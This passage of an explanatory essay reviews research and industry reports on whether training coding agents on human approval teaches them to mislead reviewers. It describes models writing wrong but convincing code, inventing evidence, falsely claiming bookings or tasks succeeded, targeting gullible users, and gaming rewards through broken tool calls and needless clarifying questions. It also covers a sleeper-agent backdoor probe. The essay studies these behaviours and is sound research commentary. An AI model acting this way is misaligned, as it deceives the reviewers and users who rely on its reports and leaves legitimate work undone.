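Wen and colleagues repeated the training with correctness as the reward, so a program had to pass every test for its puzzle to earn it. Evaluators judged the results on 160 of the original 250 puzzles. Correctness improved, and the false approval rate rose much less than it had under the two-test reward. The evaluators also became more confident, and their confidence better predicted whether a program worked.

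This is the best evidence in the study that the weak reward caused the problem. If practice on the puzzles alone had made wrong programs more convincing, the second model's wrong programs should have fooled people about as often as the first model's. But the remedy is hard to copy in code review, because a project with tests for everything that mattered would have much less need of reviewers.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes while it processes text. An earlier probe had been tested on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write faulty code when it saw a certain trigger. Given one faulty and one sound program, that probe picked out the faulty one 99.3% of the time. A similar probe, which Wen and colleagues modified to improve its performance, did little better than guessing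 on their own model. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned a distinct mode for writing faulty code, whereas a model that has only learned to pass simple tests may process its wrong programs just as it does its right ones.

### No preferences and no descriptions

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that training on the easy part of what evaluators check can produce wrong programs that also pass the tests evaluators write themselves. It doesn't directly show that training on people's preferences makes a model better at convincing them that wrong code is correct. Although the paper describes the method as RLHF, this experiment used a fixed rule about two tests instead of human preference data, and the student evaluators saw only code, without written descriptions.

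Of the three behaviours, this result is evidence for wrong code that looks right. The setting differs considerably from a pull request, because each puzzle stands alone and the students had no existing code to understand or project tests to run. A real project's tests would catch some wrong changes before a reviewer saw them. But the remaining errors could be harder to spot, since a reviewer may well spend less than nine minutes on a change and the requirements are seldom as exact as a puzzle's.

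*ACE-RLHF* (2025) used a reward model trained on preferences about coding help to improve how GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-3-8B answer people with faulty programs. The goal was Socratic replies, which guide the person to the bug through questions. The work shows that the method is practical for code, but it doesn't test whether approval can rise without a matching rise in correctness.

Wen and colleagues' other experiment did involve human preferences and written persuasion, on questions about long texts. Llama-2-7B, a general language model, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators with access to the text had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The argument is much like a pull request's description, because the model is presenting its own work to the person who will judge it.

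One version used a reward model trained on votes from ChatBotArena, a website where people compare answers from two models. Approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8, and the false approval rate rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. A second version used a reward model trained on people's judgements of this kind of argument. Approval rose by 6.0 points, and the false approval rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The evaluators' error rate in that version reached 58.5%, worse than guessing between two answers.

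Both the starting model and the trained model invented evidence, but the trained model's inventions were more convincing. For a question about open-access publishing, it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and the evaluator agreed because the statistics seemed to support the answer. The trained model's arguments were also more consistent, while the starting model sometimes argued for one answer and ended by defending the other, a sign that something was wrong.

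### The dispute over the experiments

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, report that they first tried to build on that work. They re-ran the training on questions about texts, with the ChatBotArena reward model, and got the original pattern, in which the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models gave the same answer, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

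They traced this to the training code, which cut the texts from an average of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) to 482. By the estimate of GPT-4o, another language model, 86 to 88% of the shortened texts no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model wasn't given the text. The model in training usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, so the main thing left to learn was how to argue persuasively.

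Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text, which required a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, that accepts much longer texts. They also told it to reason before answering, whereas the original model had answered first, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

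In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but shortened the texts again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full text explains most of the improvement. But the original pattern, with the reward rising as accuracy fell, did not return. They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for that pattern. This run contradicts that conclusion, because changing the model and the instructions was enough to remove the pattern even with shortened texts. They acknowledge that they didn't separate those two changes. Each run took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and they had a small academic budget.

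They also didn't repeat the part with human evaluators, and their accuracy figures can't replace it. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly still gets 28% wrong, and nobody has measured how convincing those wrong answers are. Overall accuracy and the false approval rate could rise together, which would make the model more useful on average but its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

The programming experiment had a milder form of the same fault. The code cut puzzle descriptions to 384 tokens, which shortened roughly 30% of them in Chandna and colleagues' check (about 35% according to their summary). It also limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which could have rewarded dense code, since a longer program would be cut off and probably fail. This limit may partly explain the tangled style that made the students' task harder. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun the programming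 study, but they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of its effect.

The December 2025 version of the critique includes a reply from the original researchers. They describe the work as a model organism, meaning a model built to have a certain failure so that researchers can study it. They write that the flaws in the reward were deliberate, because they wanted to see what a flawed reward does to people's judgement. They didn't instruct the model to deceive, show it examples of deception or explicitly reward it for deceiving. They add that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts, so they shorten them. The reward model that never saw the text was meant to represent a judge without the time to check a long document.

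This is partly convincing, because any training on approval uses a flawed reward, and a developer can produce misleading behaviour without wanting it. But the original paper presents its method as standard and innocuous practice and doesn't mention the shortened texts. The limits of human judges might justify hiding the text from the reward model, but not hiding most of it from the answering model, which then had little chance of being right.

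The results on questions about texts are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, but they do support a narrower conclusion that when neither the model nor its reward has the information needed to tell right from wrong, training can teach the model to argue better, and people who have the text in front of them may believe it. A reward model that scored pull requests from shortened diffs would be in a similar position.

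The programming result is better supported. Its reward came from running the programs, so it partly measured correctness, and about two thirds of the descriptions reached the model in full. The run rewarded for correctness probably used the same length limits. If it did, the limits alone don't explain why the two-test reward led to so many more false approvals. It is credible that false approvals increased among these ten students. But nobody appears to have repeated the study, so the size of the increase is uncertain, as is whether it would appear with larger models and longer programs.

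Fluri later co-wrote *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), which argues more broadly that many studies of misaligned behaviour in AI need stronger evidence before people base critical safety decisions on them.

### The booking that never happened

None of these experiments tested whether a model would mislead people about what it had done, as a coding agent would by falsely claiming in a pull request that it ran the tests. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the reactions of simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to make false claims about their own actions. Carroll later helped write the critique.

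The training method was Kahneman-Tversky optimization, which learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of individual answers rather than from comparisons between answers. In each round, the current model talked to users simulated by a second language model, which also rated its answers, and the method then updated the model using those ratings. This is close to rewarding an agent for approved pull requests, because an approval is also a rating of a single piece of work.

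In one of the four settings, a user asks the chatbot to book something, such as a flight. The chatbot calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user sees the chatbot's messages but not the tool or the error. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure. The starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had been through safety training and almost never misbehaved in this setting. Within a few rounds of training, it was telling users that their booking had succeeded.

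The chatbot also learned two other ways to avoid admitting the error. It either cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather, or acted as though it had never tried to book and asked for more details. Both responses hid the failure from the user without claiming that the booking had succeeded.

This resembles the seven-state simulation in Lang and colleagues' theory, where an agent hides installation errors from its log, except that here a language model lies. It is also closer to a persuasive description than the programming puzzles are. A coding agent whose reviewers disliked reading that a test had failed would have the same incentive to leave out the failure or report a success. Automated tests would expose some of those false claims, but not a false claim to have tried the upload with a real hotel's spreadsheet.

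Language models played the users and were set up to dislike bad news, so the experiment can't show how often real people would reward a false claim. It does show that a model quickly learns to lie under ordinary training when users reward lying, even though its earlier safety training discouraged it. Williams and colleagues saw problematic behaviour increase in the same way in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion weights.

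They also had GPT-4o-mini remove the conversations it judged harmful, so that the chatbot no longer learned from them. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the chatbot began discouraging users from booking at all, which the filter was worse at recognising. Similarly, a filter for pull-request descriptions might catch outright false claims while the agent still learns to leave out the ambiguous dates.

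After training, Williams and colleagues gave the models two standard tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The results often showed no change, even though the models had learned harmful behavior in the situations they trained on. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved results on such tests but hardly reduced the harm in those situations. To detect it, a developer would have to examine the kinds of task where the reward applied, which for a coding agent means its pull requests.

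### Annotators, users and code reviewers

Williams and colleagues distinguish two groups whose verdicts can train a model. Developers pay annotators to judge outputs, and the model usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. Users judge the answers they themselves receive, and the model's input includes what they have written and sometimes information about what they are like, so it can learn to treat one user differently from another.

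One experiment used feedback from simulated users to train a chatbot that gave therapy-like advice. Some users were gullible and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful wishes, such as taking drugs, while the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to identify them from their background information and encourage them. It behaved properly with everyone else, so its behavior looks nearly harmless on average.

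The distinction also affects how much the experiments support each other. Williams and colleagues did not use real users, because repeatedly releasing a harmful model to collect ratings would have been costly and ethically doubtful. They cited the human evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study as support, and expected real users to be easier to mislead than annotators, which would make the annotator results a conservative estimate. The later critique argues that those results are probably inflated. It accepts that training on user feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products, and doubts only what Wen and colleagues' experiments show about standard training on annotators' judgments.

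Code reviewers are partly like annotators, because they judge whether work is correct, often on behalf of people who will use the software later. They are also partly like users, because they are not anonymous. An agent working in a repository can often read a maintainer's earlier comments, see which changes that person accepted and find out who maintains which part of the code. It can use this information to follow the project's conventions, as a considerate colleague would, or to learn that one maintainer always runs the code and another approves any change with tidy comments.

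Whether an agent learns to please reviewers in general or to adapt to each one depends partly on what information it has in training. If a developer pools the verdicts of thousands of reviewers and removes their names and comments, the agent can learn only what pleases reviewers in general, such as a confident description. If the agent sees a project's review history while it works and earns its reward from that project's maintainers, it can learn to adapt to each of them. The chatbot adapted to a user from only a few lines about them, and a busy project's review history contains far more. Neither experiment gave a code model such information about the person judging its work.

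## Reports from coding tools trained on their users' responses

The best-known case of user approval distorting a real product involves a chatbot. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and endorse almost anything they proposed. OpenAI later explained that the update's changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on GPT-5, quotes OpenAI's account of how it then scored that later model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training.

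Makers of coding tools also use their customers' responses to train models or choose between them, and some have published what went wrong. Their reports cover real programmers at work, unlike the experiments with puzzles and simulated users. But the companies choose what to publish and leave out most of the numbers outsiders would need to check their conclusions.

### Retraining an agent every five hours

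Composer is the model behind Cursor's coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulations, where the agent attempts tasks in imitations of real coding environments and the training system scores the results. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 how Cursor also trains it on the responses of real users. Their reason is that a simulation can imitate a computer much more easily than the person directing the agent. One round works like this:

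1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer to users.
2. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor's systems turn the responses into rewards. Each round draws on billions of tokens.
3. The training system calculates how to adjust the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its own tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

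A round takes about five hours. Cursor keeps it short so that the responses come from the current version, as with its autocomplete. Jackson and colleagues add that the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of responses. Training on older responses would also be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The fourth step matters most for correctness, since the test results don't depend on what users think. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one of the test suites, CursorBench. Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers, and the median task requires changing 181 lines. However, a check for significant regressions can miss small ones. If each version were a tenth of a percentage point less accurate than the last, and Cursor compared it only with that version, accuracy could fall 12 points in a month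 at four releases a day without any release failing the check. Jackson and colleagues do not say which earlier version they use for comparison.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, which gave different users different versions, the agent's edits reportedly persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. The reported results don't include the underlying rates, the margins of error, or how long an edit had to survive to count as persisting.

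An edit that survives is better evidence than one that a user accepted, because the user has had a chance to work with it. But the function that guesses hotels' date formats would also survive until somebody noticed a booking on the wrong day. The fall in dissatisfied follow-ups is harder to interpret. Better code would reduce these follow-ups, but so would a more reassuring summary of the same code. Faster responses may also explain some of the fall.

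### Two ways to avoid a bad verdict

Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks that Composer learned. The first involved tool calls, the commands the model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward.

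An invented example shows why training can favor broken tool calls. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure −1, and that Composer succeeds at some kind of task 20% of the time. A genuine attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. An example with a broken call is discarded, so it has no effect on the weights, as if it had earned 0. Training makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible outputs add up to 1, broken calls become more likely without ever being rewarded. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is again the better choice.

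In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depends on the edits it makes, so it could not be penalised for code it didn't write. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function, which Jackson and colleagues don't describe further, meant that asking remained advantageous however often Composer did it. Without a correction, they write, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward function until the share stabilised.

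This kind of correction can go too far. An agent should ask how the booking site knows each hotel's date convention if it can't find the answer in the code, and a reward that punished all questions would push it towards guessing. The habit is not unique to Cursor. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among the deceptive behaviours the company checks for, after earlier research found it in GPT-5.1 Thinking.

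Both hacks raised the proxy reward without raising the user's opinion of the work, so neither is persuasion. A user who receives a broken command or an unnecessary question has no code to judge, whereas overselling leads the user to judge the work too favorably. The hacks more closely resemble the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment that talked users out of booking a flight, which also gave them no occasion to complain.

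If its developer scored only the pull requests that reviewers had ruled on, an agent rewarded for merges could similarly learn to give up on difficult tasks without opening one. The developer could detect this by counting unfinished tasks, much as Cursor noticed the falling share of edits. The agent could also learn to write more persuasive descriptions, which would be harder to detect because they would appear in the figures only as a higher approval rate.

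### What users notice, and when

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model learns from live users, since the model can exploit any weakness in how Cursor collects responses and converts them into rewards. But they argue that it is also "harder for the model to get away with", because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas a simulation gives a cheating model a higher score. The users' objections then serve as a kind of bug report for each attempted hack.

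This is plausible for failures that users see. A programmer will object when the agent rewrites the wrong file, even if every test passes. But the two published hacks are weaker support for the claim than they first appear. Cursor found the unnecessary questions by monitoring its own figures, and Jackson and colleagues do not say how Cursor found the broken calls. They do not mention user complaints in either case, and in both the reward encouraged the behaviour until an engineer changed the reward.

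Feedback can also come too early to reflect a mistake. Most interactions are short, and Composer receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Suppose a developer at the booking site asks Composer to fix the French hotel's upload. The developer tries 25/12/2026, sees it work and moves on, and the edit earns a good reward. Three weeks later a guest arrives on 3 April, but the hotel expected them on 4 March. By then Cursor could have released about 100 newer versions of Composer. The developer may never connect the mistake with the edit, and an angry message about it would probably count against the version in use that day.

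Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it by definition produces a better model. But the reward captures only what users express while Cursor observes them. It reflects visible failures but not hidden ones, so training on it reduces the visible ones first, as happened in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

Cursor expects agents to work on longer tasks in the background, with users returning only every few hours. Jackson and colleagues think feedback will then be rarer but "crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. That would make Composer's feedback more like reviews of pull requests. But each judgement would cover much more code, and a user who wasn't watching will probably depend more on the agent's summary of what it did. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular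 organisations, which could learn the habits of one group of reviewers.

### Fewer suggestions and a higher acceptance rate

Cursor designed the reward for its autocomplete, Tab, to favour showing nothing when the user is likely to reject a suggestion. Jain reports that the retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If both figures are relative changes and users typed about as much as before, they accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Almost all of the improvement in the acceptance rate therefore came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. This helps users because unwanted suggestions interrupt them, but a reader who saw only the acceptance rate would probably think the model had become much better at predicting what programmers want.

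GitHub publishes similar figures for Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to existing code while a programmer works. The last column shows the same calculation for each release relative to the model it replaced.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, September 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
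| Copilot next edit suggestions, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| Copilot next edit suggestions, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

The April release had the smallest rise in acceptance rate and by far the largest rise in accepted suggestions. GitHub made the May release offer fewer suggestions because developers had complained of too many. Developers apparently welcomed the change, since the rate at which they hid suggestions fell with every release.

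An autocomplete tool can withhold a suggestion with little harm because the programmer just keeps typing, but a task that a coding agent declines is left undone. If reviewers merge 60 of an agent's 100 pull requests, and it then learns to decline 25 tasks of which only 2 would have succeeded, its merge rate rises from 60% to 77% even though it completes two fewer tasks. A developer who looked only at the merge rate would conclude that the agent had become much better at programming.

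### What GitHub and OpenAI train towards

GitHub reports in *The road to better completions* that it optimised the original Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It now also aims for "accepted and retained characters", meaning text that a programmer accepts and keeps in the final code. Its newer completion model raised that measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

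Retained code is a better signal than acceptance, and GitHub uses retained characters to compare finished models in A/B tests. It also describes a reinforcement learning stage that rewards suggestions for their quality, relevance and helpfulness, but doesn't say that retention is the reward. Users' responses therefore affect which model GitHub releases, but may not affect the weights directly. Choosing between candidates still favours whatever earns acceptance, though less strongly than training does. For next edit suggestions, GitHub trains dozens of candidates a month and tested nearly 30 over one summer before it found one good enough to release.

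An early version of GitHub's completion model learned to write longer completions padded with comments. GitHub calls this reward hacking and responded by penalising unnecessary commentary. Cursor noticed related behaviour while training Composer 2, when the model began leaving long passages of its own reasoning in code comments. That training took place in simulated environments with no human reviewers. Extra comments in an agent's pull request are therefore poor evidence that it learned to please reviewers.

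GitHub trained its first model for next edit suggestions on the company's internal pull requests. The model was too cautious: it was reluctant to touch unfinished code, often did nothing, and performed worse than an ordinary language model. GitHub attributes this to pull requests containing the final state of a change but not the steps leading to it. The company switched to recordings of volunteers editing code and later added reinforcement learning, with a large reasoning model as the grader. The grader rewards edits that are correct and diffs that are easy to read. Readable diffs make reviewers less likely to err, so rewarding them discourages the kind of tangled program that fooled the students in Wen and colleagues' study.

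Training directly on users' judgments may become more common. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026, it would train on data from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opted out (the year comes from The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*). The data include outputs that users accepted or modified and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. GitHub had already trained on data from Microsoft employees and saw acceptance rates rise in several programming languages. GitHub doesn't list pull request approvals or merges among the data, and the change excludes customers on the Business and Enterprise plans.

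OpenAI has come closest to describing an agent trained for the approval of code reviewers. It used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind the first version of its Codex agent, to write code that "closely mirrors human style and PR [pull request] preferences" (*Introducing Codex*, 2025). Matching human coding preferences was a primary goal. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an investor's summary of an interview with the developers, adds that the model had to learn to write proper pull-request descriptions and produce code that people would merge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) lists creating pull requests and reviewing code among the tasks used to train a later model.

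None of these accounts explains how OpenAI measured the preferences. It could have used reviewers' verdicts, a reward model trained on them, or a list of style rules applied by another model. Only the first two would count as training on reviewers' approval.

One detail does resemble the pattern from the experiments. OpenAI writes that codex-1 produced cleaner patches than o3, the reasoning model it was built from, and that these were ready for immediate human review. In its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), OpenAI also reports that codex-1 performed similarly to the original o3 on SWE-bench, a test of whether models can fix real software issues. The code became easier to approve while one measure of correctness stayed about the same. Clean patches are valuable in themselves, and nothing suggests that reviewers approved more faulty ones, but OpenAI has not published the false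 approval rates for the two models that would settle this.

OpenAI also trained codex-1 to support its claims with links to the files it changed and the output of the commands it ran. At launch, OpenAI instructed the model to put these links in its final response to the user, not in the body of the pull request. The person who assigned the task could follow them easily, but a colleague who read only the pull request would not see them.

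### False claims of finished work

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's cards from 2025 and 2026 include several measurements of models claiming to have done work they hadn't. Most of these tests use impossible tasks, so that any claim of success is false.

The earliest report is about codex-1. In early testing, OpenAI found that Codex often claimed success on extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that didn't exist. It then trained the model in environments altered so that key files were missing or the repository wasn't the one the task assumed. OpenAI penalized the model for results inconsistent with its actions and rewarded it for acknowledging what it lacked or was unsure of.

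OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. The coding test gives the agent an obstacle it can't overcome, such as missing network access. GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting failure on such tasks, deceived less often than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle. OpenAI also had a monitor read the models' reasoning in a representative set of real conversations. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's, but these figures cover all subjects, not just coding, and include minor cases.

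*OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reports how later models did on an impossible programming task run by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a rate from real coding tasks by OpenAI's employees. That rate covers much more than false claims, including uploads of sensitive data to unapproved services.

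| Model | Tasks | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1, before and after the added training | Made-up cases with missing files or unexpected code | Correct statements that the agent couldn't finish | 15%, then 85% |
| o3 | Coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle | Responses that misrepresent the model's actions or reasoning | 47% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | The same as for o3 | The same as for o3 | 17% |
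| GPT-5.4 | Apollo Research's impossible task | Lies about having completed it | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research's impossible task | Lies about having completed it | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real coding tasks inside OpenAI | Any action a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to | 0.25% |

These rates can't be read as a single trend over time. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, the deception rate on its impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% after the testers adopted a stricter definition of deception. Even under the same definition, newer models have not always done better. The rate was higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

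OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test closer to everyday work, in which each model continued real coding sessions by OpenAI staff from the same point, with simulated tool responses. A monitor rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often than GPT-5.4 Thinking, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. Among other increases, it more often acted as though existing work was its own. An agent that did this in a pull request would get credit for a colleague's code.

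All of these tests concern what an agent claims about its own work, so they are relevant to persuasive descriptions. The coding rates don't separate false claims to have run the tests from false claims to have finished. They also don't measure wrong code that looks right, or omissions such as leaving the ambiguous dates out of the description of the date fix.

OpenAI does not attribute the false claims to human approval in its addendum on codex-1 or in the GPT-5 card's account of deception. The addendum gives no cause. The GPT-5 card comes closer, explaining that models may learn in reinforcement learning to trick "fallible graders" because successful attempts earn a high reward. OpenAI doesn't specify whether these graders are human reviewers, reward models or incomplete sets of tests. Transformer quotes OpenAI as blaming GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour partly on "overeagerness to complete the task",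 which doesn't identify the reward behind that tendency.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the link between rewards and honesty more directly. They took versions of o3 saved during a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then could not finish its coding task without it.

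The two copies of an early version behaved much alike, but those of a late version differed widely, so by then whether the model kept its promise depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. The experiment involved automated grading and versions of o3 that OpenAI didn't release, so it doesn't show that reviewers' approval has the same effect. If approval did, an agent's candour about the ambiguous dates would depend on whether it had learned that reviewers reward candour.

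Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which pursues reward may behave honestly only because it infers that someone is grading its honesty. After OpenAI's remedial training, codex-1 admitted failure in 85% of made-up cases that resembled that training. The rate could be lower in a real repository, where the agent has less reason to expect a reward for admitting failure.

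## Experiments on whether reviewers can tell wrong code from right

To learn whether codex-1's cleaner patches mislead people, OpenAI would have to measure how often reviewers approve incorrect ones. This requires a set of patches whose correctness is already known, which ordinary projects don't keep. Experimenters can build such a set, or they can hide who wrote the code so that reviewers judge only the code itself. These experiments don't train agents on approval, so they measure how many mistakes reviewers make before an agent has had any chance to exploit them.

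### Half of the wrong assertions got through

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a stated condition doesn't hold. Automated tests consist largely of assertions, so a reviewer who reads the tests in a pull request has to judge whether the assertions check for the right results. If the agent's test for the French hotel asserts that 03/04/2026 becomes 4 March, the test passes, and only a reviewer who remembers that the French write the day first will notice the mistake.

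In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Participants saw short functions with their documentation, each paired with an assertion that a language model had written about the function's result. They had to assume that the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it accurately. An assertion counted as wrong if it would raise an error for at least one valid result. The study used 26 functions, each with one correct and one wrong assertion, and each participant judged ten assertions.

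The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but recognised only 49.0% of the wrong ones, a false approval rate of 51%. Part of this difference is leniency, since someone who accepted 62% of the assertions at random would be right about 62% of the correct ones and 38% of the wrong ones. The better measure of judgement is the gap between their acceptance rates for correct and wrong assertions, which was 23 percentage points. Half of the assertions were correct, so an accepted one was correct only 59% of the time (73.9 / (73.9 + 51.0)). If nine in ten had been correct, acceptance would have raised the chance that an assertion was correct from 90% to 93%.

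Participants' confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether the assertion was correct or wrong and whether or not they had judged it correctly. Their experience with programming, Python, assertions or language models didn't predict their accuracy either.

The assertion that fooled the most people concerned a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The wrong assertion collects every value in the first list that also occurs in the second and checks that the result matches. If a shared value occurs twice in the first list, the collection contains it twice but the correct result contains it once, so the assertion rejects a correct answer. The assertion has a clause counting duplicates, but it counts them in the result, and a correct result never has any. The assertion holds for both examples in the function's documentation. Only 10% of the participants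 who saw it recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

Participants made the opposite mistake on a function that deals with matching parentheses, where only 18% recognised the correct assertion as correct. These percentages are rough, because each assertion received only about 14 judgements on average. Even so, reviewers' errors varied a great deal from one piece of code to the next, and a single false approval rate hides that variation. An agent could raise its approval rate by making more of the kinds of fault that few people notice.

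People took an average of 123 seconds to catch a wrong assertion and 97 seconds to accept one by mistake. To learn how people spent that time, Kaufman and colleagues asked ten more programmers to think aloud as they worked on five of the functions. In 31 of the 50 cases, the programmer read the English text first and then looked for confirmation in the code. Most judged the assertions by comparing them clause by clause with the documentation. In 18 of the 29 cases where they thought the assertion was wrong, they worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, they used the example to confirm a suspicion they already had. People who notice nothing odd may therefore never look for the input that would expose the fault, such as 03/04/2026 in the date fix.

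The 51% may not apply to code review, for several reasons. The functions were short and self-contained. Half of the assertions were wrong by design, whereas people usually work with code that is mostly sound and may reasonably expect it to be. Kaufman and colleagues had also removed trivial or very long assertions, which left the more plausible ones. But nobody had trained a model to get these assertions past a reviewer, and the rate is still close to the one Wen and colleagues measured after training their model.

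### Comments that add confidence

Kaufman and colleagues originally set out to test explanations, which they expected to help. Most of the assertions came with a short comment in plain English. Some comments matched the assertion exactly, while others claimed more than it checked, left out part of what it checked, or did both. Overall, people with a comment were no more accurate than people without one, even when the comment was exact. People with a comment spent between 105 and 115 seconds on the task, compared with 94 for people without one.

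Comments that left something out did the most harm. People who read them had about 42% lower odds of a right answer than people who read exact comments, and they were more confident than people who had no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). The evidence for lower accuracy is modest (p = 0.037, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), but the finding is relevant to persuasive descriptions that contain no false statement, like one that leaves out the ambiguous dates.

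Comments also make people more willing to use code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers solve a JavaScript puzzle on their own for up to ten minutes. The programmers then received GPT-4's solution, with or without comments, and could revise their answer. Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely the final program resembled GPT-4's, excluding comments from the comparison.

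Programmers who received the commented version adopted more of its code (a coefficient of 0.336 on the combined similarity score, p = 0.027). Expertise made no detectable difference to the effect. The paper prints the p-value for the statistical model as a whole as 0.46, but this is probably a misprint, since the test statistic beside it implies about 0.046, which is only just significant.

All of GPT-4's solutions were correct, so the experiment can't show whether comments would have made programmers equally likely to adopt faulty code. Adopting these solutions was a good decision, and the comments may simply have helped people understand them. Li and colleagues recommend that makers of coding tools include comments in generated code so that programmers use more of it. A tool trained on adoption would learn to do this without the recommendation, and nothing in that training would limit the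 comments to correct code.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, varied how much an AI reviewer explained its recommendations. Thirty-four participants each decided whether to accept nine real pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. The reviewer, built on GPT-4o, recommended accepting or rejecting each one. Participants saw only the recommendation for some pull requests, the recommendation with written reasons for others, and both of these plus explanations attached to particular lines of the diff for the rest.

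| What participants saw | Trust in the system (out of 5) | Decisions that followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.41 | 66.7% |
| Recommendation and reasons | 3.77 | 89.2% |
| Recommendation, reasons and explanations attached to lines | 3.99 | 77.5% |

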